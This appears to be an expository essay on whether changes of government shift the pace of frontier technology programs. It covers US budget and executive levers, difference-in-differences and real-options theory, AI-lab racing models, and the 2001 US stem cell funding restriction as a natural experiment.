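# Do Changes of Government Measurably Shift the Pace of Frontier Technology Programs?

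## How a change of government could alter the pace of a technology, and how to measure it

A change of government happens when a new head of government or a new ruling party takes office after an election. Such changes matter to technology because governments pay for much early research, buy many of the first products and decide what companies may sell or export. A frontier technology program is an organized effort, public or private, to build something that does not yet exist or work reliably, such as a Moon rocket, a fusion reactor or a more capable AI model. New presidents and prime ministers have often canceled such programs, redirected them or revived those a predecessor had dropped.

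None of this necessarily changes the pace of a technology, meaning how fast a program or field reaches technical milestones or produces results. Private money can keep work going after a government cuts its budget, and a larger budget may not bring results any sooner. Every estimate of an effect on pace depends on a guess about what would have happened if the other candidate had won, because nobody can observe that.

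### What a new US president can do alone

The quickest tool is the executive order, a written directive to the federal government. Its legal force comes from either the president's constitutional powers or a power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). A president can sign an order quickly and a successor can undo it just as quickly, so a laboratory planning a ten-year project has to allow for reversals. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it in 2009.

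Changes in appointments and staffing take effect more slowly and attract less notice. Presidents choose the heads of the agencies that fund research, and they can leave posts empty. According to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026), 16 of the 27 institutes and centers of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had no director that month. The government's personnel office had also just finalized a new job category for career officials whose work it considers "policy-influencing."

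An administration can also end grants and contracts that are already running. On August 21, 2025, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH terminate more than $783 million in active research grants (University of Washington, *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation*, 2025). The majority sent disputes over such terminations to the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money, so a researcher could win there long after the laboratory had let its staff go. The order was a partial stay of lower-court judgments (SCOTUSblog, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, 2025), an interim ruling that did not finally settle whether the cancellations were lawful.

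Export rules are another way a government can alter the pace of a technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies need an export license. Congress has already delegated this power, so a new administration can tighten or loosen the rules without a new law.

### What needs Congress

The Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law, and a president cannot get around that with an executive order. The president starts the yearly process with a budget request, but the request is not binding.

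The National Science Foundation's (NSF) *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process* describes the budget calendar. In July, more than a year before the fiscal year starts, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies guidance on funding levels and priorities. The agencies draft proposals, OMB makes the final decisions, and the president sends the request to Congress around the first Monday in February. From March to June, the House and Senate set their own spending levels, and their appropriations committees write bills through 12 subcommittees. Over the summer, the two chambers amend the bills, settle their differences and send them to the president to sign. If Congress has not agreed by October 1, when the fiscal year starts, it has to pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually keeps agencies near the previous year's funding level, or parts of the government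 shut down.

This calendar delays a new president's influence on the budget. On January 20 the fiscal year is almost four months old, and the outgoing administration has done most of the work on the next request. New presidents usually send a late, revised request for the fiscal year that starts that October. The first request their own staff prepare from start to finish covers a fiscal year that begins about 20 months after the inauguration.

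Congress may ignore the president's budget request. For fiscal year 2026 the White House proposed deep cuts to science. Zhang (2026), in *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*, reports that Congress cut NSF by 3.4%, to about $8.75 billion, and gave the Energy Department's Office of Science 1.9% more. For 2027 the administration asked for about $3.96 billion for NSF, a cut of 55%. The House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate's bill about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, notes that the stopgap running to December 11, 2026 holds NASA at $24.4 billion against a request of $18.8 billion. Using budget requests to measure the effect of the 2025 change of government would therefore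 count cuts that Congress has so far refused to make.

Congress can also restrain the other levers. When the Energy Department canceled hundreds of clean-energy grants in 2025, it said they no longer served "program goals or agency priorities." Zhang reports that language accompanying the 2026 appropriations limits the department's use of that reason. While it lasts, the stopgap also blocks an OMB rule that would give political appointees authority over research grants. Kovac (2026) explains in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process* that panels of expert reviewers now assess those grants.

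After Congress enacts funding, the president can still lawfully withhold money in two ways, according to *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The president may defer spending within the fiscal year for a few narrow reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency. The president may also propose a rescission, which is a permanent cancellation, and withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation in that time, the agency must make the money available.

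The 45-day limit is weakest at the end of the fiscal year. In August 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out, a maneuver known as a pocket rescission. The Supreme Court let that cancellation stand at an early stage of the case without deciding whether the tactic was legal, according to *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026), from the opinion outlet The UnPopulist. On September 25, 2026 the administration used the maneuver again on almost $1 billion. Four days later, GAO repeated its view in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a president may not hold money past its expiry date. The same maneuver would work on any research money close enough to expiring.

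An agency can also spend slowly. NSF committed $6.4 billion to research in fiscal year 2026, down from $8.3 billion the year before, and ended the year with more than $1 billion uncommitted, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). Its awards fell from 10,937 in 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026. NSF has two years to spend its research money, so some of the drop may turn out to be delay. NIH started slowly but spent its whole outside research budget of about $34 billion. Noam Ross, co-founder of Grant Witness, which compiled the NSF figures, attributed the difference between the agencies to the restrictions Congress had written into their appropriations.

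Parliamentary systems have fewer of these gaps between announcement and funding, because the prime minister normally leads a majority in the legislature and a new government can usually pass the budget it proposes. A government may have less control over the budget if it relies on a coalition partner or lacks a majority. Governments can also fall between scheduled elections, so the timing of changes is less regular than in the United States.

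### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Announced policy, meaning what a government declares it will do, is the easiest outcome to record and a poor guide to the other outcomes. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. A budget request also belongs in this category, because it is an announcement with a figure attached.

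Money is what agencies actually commit to laboratories and companies. Direction is what that money is for, and it can change a great deal while the total stays the same. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, a commentary on NSF's accounts, reports that the foundation's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026. Within that account, the directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%, while the six traditional research directorates lost 16%, or $860 million. The biology directorate lost 27%. Measuring only the total would miss these changes.

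A change of government can affect where research takes place. If a government withdraws support, researchers can join colleagues abroad and companies can open laboratories there. National statistics then show a decline, though the field as a whole may be moving as fast as before. States, companies or donors within the country can also replace the lost money, which is called substitution.

Pace is the last step in the causal chain, and few studies measure it directly. Most use a proxy, such as the number of scientific papers or patents, launch dates, or scores on a technical test. Each proxy has faults. A count of papers, for example, gives a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough.

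### Why before and after is not enough

Measuring how a change of government affects a field requires an estimate of what the field would have produced without the change, called the counterfactual. Comparing output before and after an election can mislead, because a young field often grows quickly whatever the government does. Suppose that a new government restricts funding for one field of biology, and three years later researchers in that field publish 126 papers a year, up from 100. The restriction still slowed the field if they would otherwise have published more than 126.

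Difference-in-differences, a common way to estimate a policy's effect, compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same years in a similar group that the policy did not affect. The numbers below are invented.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected field | 100 | 126 | 1.26 |
| Comparison field | 250 | 500 | 2.00 |
| Affected field without the policy (estimate) | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |

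The comparison field doubled. If the affected field would otherwise have doubled too, it should have reached 200 papers. It reached 126, which is 37% short, even though the before-and-after comparison showed growth of 26%.

The example compares growth factors because the two fields differ in size. Subtracting raw counts would mean expecting the small field to gain 250 papers, as the large one did. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn growth factors into differences. Here, 0.23 for the affected field minus 0.69 for the comparison field gives −0.46, which converts back to 63% of the expected output.

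This comparison depends on the assumption that the two fields would otherwise have grown at the same rate. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) describes what makes that assumption believable. It studies a 2001 US funding restriction, and its design is a good model for such a test. The policy should come as a surprise, because scientists who expect it may change their plans beforehand, and the "before" figures would then already contain part of the effect. The comparison group should be unaffected by the policy, resemble the affected group beforehand, and be a group that could be expected to develop the same way afterward. The two groups should not have begun to diverge before the policy.

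The outcome also needs measuring over several years. A grant that a new government refuses today would have paid for experiments next year and papers after that, so an early count can miss the loss. An early count can also exaggerate the loss if researchers later find other money.

### Standing problems

Election dates are usually known in advance and polls give some indication of the result, so the cleaner tests come from very close elections, or from decisions that a new government makes later and researchers could not predict.

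There are also few changes of government to study. Between 1993 and 2025 the White House passed from one party to the other six times. Three of those changes came in years of wider upheaval, with a recession and the September 11 attacks in 2001, a deep recession in 2009, and a pandemic in 2021. A comparison group can correct for some of these shocks, but only those that affect both fields about equally. Furman and colleagues also warn that when a policy belongs to one presidency, its effect is hard to separate from everything else about that presidency. Pooling many countries gives more elections but requires comparing very different programs.

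A new government is more likely to cancel a project that is late and over budget than one that is doing well. If canceled programs then achieve less than surviving ones, part of the difference existed before the election. Economists call this selection, and it makes changes of government look more damaging than they are.

A four-year term can end before the decisions made during it produce results. A rocket that flies under one president may exist because of a contract signed two presidents earlier, so attributing each milestone to the president in office at the time can credit or blame the wrong person.

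### From a shortfall to a delay

A shortfall of 37% does not by itself say how far a field has fallen behind. In a field that grows at a steady rate, output doubles at regular intervals, and the delay is the time it would take to grow from the actual level to the expected one. If d is the fractional shortfall, the field stands at 1 − d of its expected output, so it has to multiply by 1/(1 − d) to make up the gap. The number of doublings in that factor is its base-2 logarithm, which gives the time shift:

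time shift = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − d))

A shortfall of d = 0.37 gives a factor of 1/0.63, or about 1.59, which is two-thirds of a doubling. That is a delay of about 16 months in a field that doubles every two years and about 4 months in one that doubles every six months. A shortfall of one half always means a delay of exactly one doubling time, and a shortfall of 10% delays the slower field by less than 4 months.

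The d in the formula has to be a shortfall in output. NSF's research commitments fell by 23% in 2026, but using 23% for d would assume that results fall in proportion to dollars, which is one of the things a study should test. The formula also doesn't help with a single project that has a launch date, because the schedule slip is already measured in time.

The delay also describes only one moment. It shrinks to nothing if the field later returns to its old trend line, but keeps getting longer if the policy has slowed the growth itself. For example, if a field's doubling time lengthens from two years to three, its output after six years is half what it would have been, and the field is two years behind. After twelve years, its output is a quarter of what it would have been, and the field is four years behind.

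## What economic and political theory predicts

An election can slow a project before the vote, because a company that does not know which party will soon write the rules or control funding may wait until it does. Bernanke (1983) gave the classic version of this argument in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, which examines when an investor should commit to an irreversible project if more information is on its way. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea into a general theory in *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treat the chance to invest as an option that can be used only once. An investor who uses it early gives up the value of waiting to see how things turn out.

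### The value of waiting

Suppose a company is considering a project that costs 100, and an election is a year away. The project will be worth 150 if one party wins and 70 if the other does, and each is equally likely to win. The company can invest today, or wait and invest only if the first party wins. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a gain of 50 next year is worth 45.5 today.

| | Good result | Bad result | Average value today |
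|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +50 | −30 | 10 |
| Wait a year | +45.5 | 0 | 22.7 |

The company waits, even though investing now would make money on average, because keeping its option open gains it an extra 12.7.

Bernanke (1980), in the working paper that preceded the article, reduced the decision to a rule: a company should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Here, investing now carries a one-half chance of losing 30, or an average loss of 15. Delay costs only 2.3, the year's interest the company would lose on the good outcome.

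A larger gain from the good result has little effect on this choice. Even if the favorable party's victory made the project worth 200, the company would still wait, because waiting would be worth 45.5 and investing today would be worth 35. The bad result doesn't have to be likely either, since with the original numbers, waiting is better whenever the company puts the chance of the bad result above about 13%.

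The size of the slowdown is less clear. Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information, and Bernanke points out that uncertainty that will not shrink soon has no effect on the decision. An investor with a long record to go on also learns little from one more event. Bernanke illustrates this with an urn of white marbles for favorable outcomes and black marbles for unfavorable ones, to which the investor adds a marble after each new outcome. If the urn holds one of each, another black marble lowers the estimated chance of a favorable outcome from 50% to 33%. If it holds ten of each, the estimate falls only to 48%. The next election should therefore hardly change the plans of a company in a field that both parties have treated alike for decades, while a company in a field that no president has yet regulated has more reason to wait.

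The pause may also be temporary. Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) models a company that expects a one-time tax change of unknown size. The company stops investing until it learns the size, then carries out the projects it had shelved, which produces a short boom. A study with data only up to election day would include the pause but not the recovery.

Theory doesn't settle whether greater uncertainty raises or lowers a company's capital in the long run. Abel and Eberly (1999), in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, show that it can do either, because companies that cannot undo an investment are more cautious about making one but also get stuck with capital they would like to sell.

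Long construction times can also reverse the argument. If a project takes years to build, only companies that started early can profit from a sudden rise in demand, and a company that can shelve or sell a half-built project limits its losses. The finance magazine CFO (2013) traces this point to an influential 1996 paper. An upcoming election might therefore delay a rocket with only one possible customer but not a data center that its owner could sell to someone else.

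### Why racing companies may ignore elections

The company in the example had no competitors. Now suppose that a rival will use the year to build a lead, which will cost the company 15 in today's money whichever party wins. Waiting is then worth 22.7 − 15 = 7.7. Investing now is still worth 10, so the company goes ahead before the election. It would wait only if it put the chance of the bad result above about 57%.

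Economists use the term preemption for a company moving earlier than it would like so that a rival cannot move first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption between two companies equalizes their profits, because each has a reason to move slightly before the other and this rush eliminates the advantage of being first. Grenadier (2002) found that competition removes much of the value of waiting.

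Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, applied the idea to research. Two companies want the same patent and the winner takes everything. Neither knows whether its research will succeed or what the patent will eventually be worth. A company without a rival should wait until the expected value of the project reaches β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

β = ½ [1 − 2μ/σ² + √((1 − 2μ/σ²)² + 8r/σ²)]

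Here r is the interest rate, μ is the expected growth rate of the patent's value and σ is its volatility. With 5% interest, no expected growth and 20% volatility, the company invests only once the project is worth 1.86 times its cost. If political uncertainty doubles the volatility, the multiple rises to 3.3. In the extreme case where the first company to invest gets everything and an identical rival could move at any moment, the multiple falls to 1, so the company invests as soon as it expects to do slightly better than break even, however uncertain the politics.

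Uncertainty can even speed up investment. Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998), in *Strategic Growth Options*, consider an early investment that lets a company take a larger share of a future market by keeping competitors out or making them scale back. If that advantage is strong, greater uncertainty makes the early investment more attractive.

The companies building the most capable AI models seem to be in a race of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that firms spend on AI because they fear what happens if a competitor succeeds first, however likely they think success is. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case. The first developer of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, takes nearly all the gains, but a disaster caused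 by either developer would hit both. In the model, waiting therefore protects nobody, and the size of the possible disaster does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

Governments can influence such a race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Once that risk is high enough relative to the gains, each company wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." A new government could affect companies in this position a great deal if it could bind every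 rival and check that they comply, whereas a change in one country's research budget should barely affect them. Binding every rival is much harder when some are foreign, since a new government's laws may not reach them.

Competition doesn't always make companies move faster. Fudenberg and Tirole found that late adoption can survive if the gain from going first is small. For some parameter values in Weeds's model, two competing companies both wait longer than a lone company would, because whoever invests first sets off a race. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage*, study markets where followers benefit from what the pioneer has done. Each company hopes the other will go first, and both enter too late. So the prediction that racing companies ignore elections holds only if there is a first-mover advantage that survives the rival's response,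 a condition that Weeds (2002) spells out in *Real Options and Game Theory*. Fields where a follower can cheaply copy the leader don't meet this condition.

### Veto players

When the government is the investor, the effect of a change of government depends heavily on how easily new leaders can change existing policy. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, counts a country's veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before policy can change. A British-style system under one governing party has a single veto player. US legislation normally needs the agreement of three: the president, the House and the Senate. Policy becomes harder to change as veto players multiply, as their preferences move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united.

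In a hypothetical budget dispute, a program receives $10 billion a year. The new president wants to spend $4 billion, the House $8 billion and the Senate $9 billion, and each accepts any figure closer to its own preference than $10 billion is. The Senate would reject anything below $8 billion, so the president could get at most a 20% cut rather than the 60% promised in the campaign. If the Senate wanted $11 billion, it would reject any cut. A prime minister with a disciplined one-party majority who wanted $4 billion would get it. Congress's recent refusals to make the deep cuts that the White House requested for NSF fit this pattern.

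Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* that policy becomes more stable as the ideological distance between veto players grows. A new president whose party controls both chambers should therefore change policy more than one who faces a hostile Congress.

Separated powers protect a program only if it continues during a deadlock. The usual US stopgap funding keeps a laboratory with steady costs running, but a reactor project that needs three times as much money next year to begin construction will stall. Separated powers also make it harder to revive a program that Congress has closed, because a later president needs the agreement of the same three players to restart it.

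An executive order bypasses most of this, so a program that rests on one is about as exposed to a change of government as a program under a British-style single-party government.

### Tying a successor's hands

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) analyzes two parties that take turns in office and want to spend public money on different things. A governing party that knows it may lose has less reason to save, because its opponents may spend the money on something it doesn't want. Borrowing lets the party fund its own priorities now and leave its successor to repay the debt. In the model, debt therefore grows larger as the parties disagree more and as the incumbents become more likely to lose.

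Their theory concerns debt, but the same motive applies to a technology program. Suppose that finishing a program will cost another 60 and the next government values the result at 50, so it would cancel. If the outgoing government has signed contracts with a termination fee of 15, canceling saves only 45, so the new government finishes the program. Spreading the work across many congressional districts has a similar effect, because it gives more members of Congress a reason to oppose cancellation.

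When governments tie their successors' hands, programs should survive more changes of government than the parties' disagreements would suggest. This doesn't necessarily make the technology advance faster, because a protected program can keep absorbing money that a better design could have used. The theory also predicts a burst of commitments just before an expected defeat. That makes the effect of elections harder to measure, because the outgoing government's last year, the natural baseline for comparison, is not a normal year.

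### Substitution by other funders

Suppose a government pays for half of a field and cuts its contribution by 40%, and other funders replace three-quarters of the loss. The field's total funding falls by 5%. If the government had been the only funder and nobody had replaced the loss, the same cut would have reduced the field's funding by 40%.

Companies are most likely to step in where they can sell the result. When anyone can use a discovery, each possible funder has a reason to wait for another to pay, much like the waiting game that Dai and colleagues describe. Large projects are also harder to fund piecemeal. Ten donors can each support a few laboratories, but a Moon rocket is useless until it is finished. Even willing funders need time to organize, and laboratories lose staff in the meantime.

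Private funding can replace lost public money, but it cannot offset a ban on a line of research or the refusal of an export license, because these restrict private funders as well as public ones.

### Predictions and their weakest assumptions

The argument that companies delay investment until after an election depends heavily on the assumption that the election settles policy. But a company planning a ten-year project learns from a US presidential election what the rules will be for perhaps four of those years, so delay just before the vote should be modest. The greater damage may be to projects that never become attractive because investors expect the rules to keep changing.

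The veto-player argument assumes that the players can block one another. The late rescissions and slow spending of 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on that assumption for the United States, because money that Congress had approved did not reach its recipients on time.

The four arguments predict when companies invest and when policies change, but they don't explain how fast research turns money into results. A field held back by a shortage of ideas or trained people may not slow down when it loses funding.

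With those reservations, the arguments give predictions that evidence could contradict.

| Feature | A change of government should affect pace most when | It should affect pace least when | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | One public body pays for nearly everything | Many public and private funders pay | Fields with a single public funder keep pace after deep cuts |
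| Size | The program is one large project that nobody can split | The work consists of many small projects | Large single projects slip no more than groups of small ones |
| Schedule | The work takes longer than one presidency | Results arrive within a term | New governments cancel long and short projects equally often |
| Legal basis | The program rests on executive orders | Statutes and long contracts protect it | New governments reverse statutes as readily as orders |
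| Competition | The company has no rival, or followers can copy the leader cheaply | Private rivals are racing for a lasting lead | Racing companies cut research before close elections |
| Government's tool | A rule binds all competitors at once | A budget cut affects one funder | Budget cuts slow a field as much as prohibitions do |

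## A natural experiment: US funding of human embryonic stem cell research

In 2001 a new US president restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), then a young field, but not for neighboring fields of biology, so researchers can compare what happened to each. These cells come from embryos a few days old, can keep multiplying in a laboratory and can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to study how embryos develop and to grow replacement tissue for patients. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, so many religious groups and opponents of abortion object to the research.

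### From the discovery to the August 2001 rule

Congress restricted federal funding for this research before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs). The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, passed in 1995, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. It does not apply to private money, and a biotechnology company, Geron, funded James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin when he isolated the first hESCs in 1998.

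The Clinton administration then looked for a way to fund research on the cells without breaking the law. The top lawyer at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, concluded that the cells were not embryos, so NIH could support work on them if federal money had not paid for extracting them. In August 2000 NIH published guidelines on that basis and invited proposals, which it planned to review the following March. The presidential election fell between those dates, and its result stayed in dispute until December. The candidates, Al Gore and George W. Bush, had sharply different policies on the issue.

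As Furman and colleagues recount, the Bush administration put the proposals on hold and asked NIH for a report on the state of the science. On August 9, 2001, Bush announced a compromise that surprised many scientists. Federal money could pay for research on existing hESC lines (populations of cells that each descend from one embryo), but not on newer ones. States, companies and donors could still fund any hESC research.

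The rule also allowed the first federal funding for hESC research, because the Clinton administration had invited proposals but made no grants. Federal spending on the field was about $24 million in 2005, and NIH reported $88 million for fiscal year 2008. So hESC scientists lost money they had reason to expect rather than money they had been receiving. The right counterfactual is a Gore administration, which would probably have let NIH fund work on new lines too, as long as someone else paid to extract the cells.

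The cutoff date mattered because few of the existing lines were of good quality. Laboratories had grown most of them on mouse cells, and the resulting contamination made them a poor basis for treatments. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count in which NIH had approved 78 lines, but only 21 qualified for research and scientists actively used 4. Scientists with federal grants who wanted to study newer lines with private money had to run a physically separate laboratory.

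### A reversal, a lawsuit and a pause

Barack Obama removed the cutoff by executive order on March 9, 2009. NIH published new guidelines in July and approved the first cell lines under them on December 2, almost nine months after the order. The order could not override the Dickey Amendment, so federal money still cannot pay for extracting the cells.

Two researchers who worked with adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, then sued. They argued that the guidelines violated the Dickey Amendment and forced them to compete with hESC scientists for grants. On August 23, 2010, a federal judge found that they would probably win and ordered NIH to stop funding hESC research. An appeals court suspended the order 17 days later and overturned it in April 2011. The case, Sherley v. Sebelius, ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

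Aaron Levine, a public policy researcher at Georgia Tech, surveyed US stem cell scientists after the injunction and reported in 2011 that the uncertainty had disrupted the work of scientists who used other kinds of stem cells as well as those who used hESCs. The survey recorded scientists' impressions, so it cannot show how many results the interruption prevented.

The rules tightened again under the second Trump administration. On January 23, 2026, NIH stopped considering new hESC lines and asked the public whether newer methods could replace the cells (NIH, 2026). Scientists may still use the 503 lines NIH had already approved. NIH's reasons were that few people were still submitting lines, that it had last approved one in December 2023, and that its support for hESC research had been roughly flat since 2019. Its support for induced pluripotent stem cells (adult cells reprogrammed to behave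 like embryonic ones) was still rising.

Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026) quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calling the step a "temporary pause". The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) asked NIH to lift it, while the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute's *Public Comment* (2026) supported it. NIH had announced no further decision by early December 2026. So far the pause is much milder than the 2001 rule, because scientists can now choose from hundreds of lines, compared with 21 then.

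### What citations to 16 papers show

Furman and colleagues used difference-in-differences with two comparisons at once. They compared US scientists with foreign ones, and hESC research with another new field.

Furman and colleagues started from a report that NIH published in June 2001 at the Bush administration's request. It lists 17 important papers on hESCs, 16 of which appear in the citation database Web of Science. For each year up to 2007, the researchers counted the new papers that cited any of these 16 and noted whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. Anyone who worked with hESCs would almost certainly have to cite at least one of the 16, so the citing papers trace the research that grew out of the early discoveries.

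The comparison field was RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing individual genes. Furman and colleagues took 51 core RNAi papers from a list by Ambion, a company that sold products for such research. US scientists pioneered both RNAi and hESC research in 1998, and in 2001 biologists considered the two discoveries about equally important. Before 2001, both had spread abroad at similar rates. No government restricted RNAi. Laboratories did not use both methods because they are so different, so scientists who gave up on hESCs were unlikely to move into RNAi and raise its output.

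The fields were not a perfect match. The RNAi papers drew about 68 citations a year each, against 32 for the hESC papers. Nearly three-quarters of the core RNAi papers came from US-based corresponding authors, compared with 5 of the 16 on hESCs. The design can tolerate these differences because it tests only whether the gap between US and foreign citations changed more in one field than in the other, after adjusting for each core paper's general popularity, its age and the calendar year.

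| Period | US shortfall in hESC research | Rough equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 23 months |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 28 months |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 11 months |

The overall shortfall was 35–40% according to the paper's summary, and 41% for 2002–2007 in its main model. US output fell to 40% of the level predicted from the comparisons in 2003, then rose to between 66% and 74% over the next three years. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

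The delays in the table come from applying the time-shift formula to these shortfalls, assuming that US output doubled every 22 months. This was the growth rate of US hESC papers between 2002–2005 and 2006–2008 in Moon and Cho's counts. That growth includes the recovery, so the normal doubling time and the delays were probably longer. The delays measure how far US scientists had fallen behind their expected position, not how far research was delayed worldwide.

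### Waiting, relocation and other explanations

The August rule can't explain most of the 2001 decline. Furman and colleagues say projects take six months to a year to publish, so scientists had begun most of that year's papers before Bush announced the rule. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty around the election, which fits the theory that people postpone commitments until they know the rules. But some papers from early 2001 would have been under way before the campaign ended, so part of the estimated decline may be noise from a very small field.

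Waiting does not explain the later years either. Scientists knew the rules after August 2001, so if they had merely shelved their projects, output should have recovered. But the gap was widest in 2003, either because the restriction itself held work back or because scientists needed a couple of years to find other money and build separate laboratories.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with papers that had appeared next to the 16 core papers in the same journals, and again found a large early shortfall and a recovery. When they compared hESC research with research on adult and animal stem cells, only a dip in 2002 and 2003 remained. They consider this comparison contaminated because scientists could easily switch from hESCs to other stem cells.

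But if US scientists had switched to other stem cells, US output on those cells would have risen, and the hESC shortfall would look larger in this comparison, not smaller. The result makes more sense if the damage spread to research on other stem cells, as it could have in laboratories that worked with several kinds. It would also make sense if the United States was losing ground in all stem cell research for reasons unrelated to Bush's rule, in which case the RNAi comparison exaggerates the harm.

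Relocation can also inflate the estimate. Suppose US and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers, but the policy moved 20 of the US papers abroad. The US total is then 80 and the foreign total 120. US output is a third lower relative to foreign output, although it is only a fifth lower than it would have been and world output is unchanged.

Worldwide output is the better measure of the pace of the field as a whole. Furman and colleagues interpret one of their estimates as the change in worldwide hESC output relative to RNAi, and it shows no significant change after 2001. But the study has only 16 core papers, so it could easily miss a moderate slowdown.

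### Why paper counts show no lasting loss

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached a different conclusion by counting the hESC papers themselves. They found 1,847 published from 1999 to 2010 in Scopus, a large database of scientific articles. The US share was 34%, the same as in RNAi and higher than in other stem cell research, where it was 29% over the same years and 31% since 1980. They concluded that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of US hESC research, though they too saw a lag in the early years.

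| Study | What it counted | Compared with | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman and colleagues | Papers citing 16 core hESC papers, up to 2007 | RNAi, and foreign authors | 59% short in 2002–2003, 29% short in 2004–2007 |
| Vakili and colleagues | 1,847 hESC papers, 1999–2010 | RNAi and other stem cell research | 34% share, about the same as in the other fields |
| Moon and Cho | 993 hESC papers, 1998–2008 | RNAi | Share rose from 22% to 31% while the RNAi share fell |

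Much of the disagreement comes from the period studied. Scientists worldwide published only 42 hESC papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so later years dominate a total that runs to 2010. Even if the policy had prevented 20 US papers in those five years, adding them back would raise the US share by less than one percentage point. A count over the whole period could hardly detect an early shortfall like the one Furman and colleagues found.

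The studies also counted different things. A paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using hESCs, and a paper on an entirely new approach may cite none of the 16. Moon and Cho trace the older disputes about US performance to this difference. Studies that counted citations to Thomson's paper tended to find a decline, while those that counted work deriving or using hESC lines did not. In the second group, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) report in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that the US contribution stayed high throughout the decade.

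Vakili and colleagues also had almost no data from before the policy, so they could not measure how the US share of hESC research changed. They compared it with the US share of other fields, and their conclusion holds only if the shares would have been about the same without the policy.

Trends in the US share of papers depend heavily on the starting point. In Moon and Cho's counts, the US share of RNAi papers fell from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–2008, as other countries caught up with a US discovery, while the US share of hESC papers rose. The restricted field therefore looks more successful, but its early share is based on just 14 papers with US authors, so a few more or fewer would change the trend.

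All three studies are compatible with a US lag in the early 2000s that had mostly disappeared by the end of the decade, but they disagree about how large it was. The estimate by Furman and colleagues is more informative for the early years because it measures change over time against a comparison field, though its size depends heavily on the choice of that field.

### New lines and foreign bans

The rule seems to have most hindered work on deriving new cell lines. Moon and Cho sorted hESC papers by subject and found that the US share of papers on deriving new lines fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. Over the same periods, the US share of papers on turning hESCs into other cell types rose from 25% to 32%, and then to 33%. Chinese, South Korean and British scientists all increased their share of derivation papers in 2002–2005.

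These percentages come from very few papers. US authors contributed to five derivation papers in 2002–2005 and would have needed nine to keep a 25% share. Moon and Cho's statistical test still indicates that chance would not easily explain a count as low as five, given how active US scientists were in the rest of the field.

The Dickey Amendment barred federal funding for derivation before Bush's rule and still does, so the rule did not take derivation grants away from anybody. It made new lines less useful, because a scientist who derived one could not share it with colleagues who depended on federal grants. The four missing papers may reflect that loss of users.

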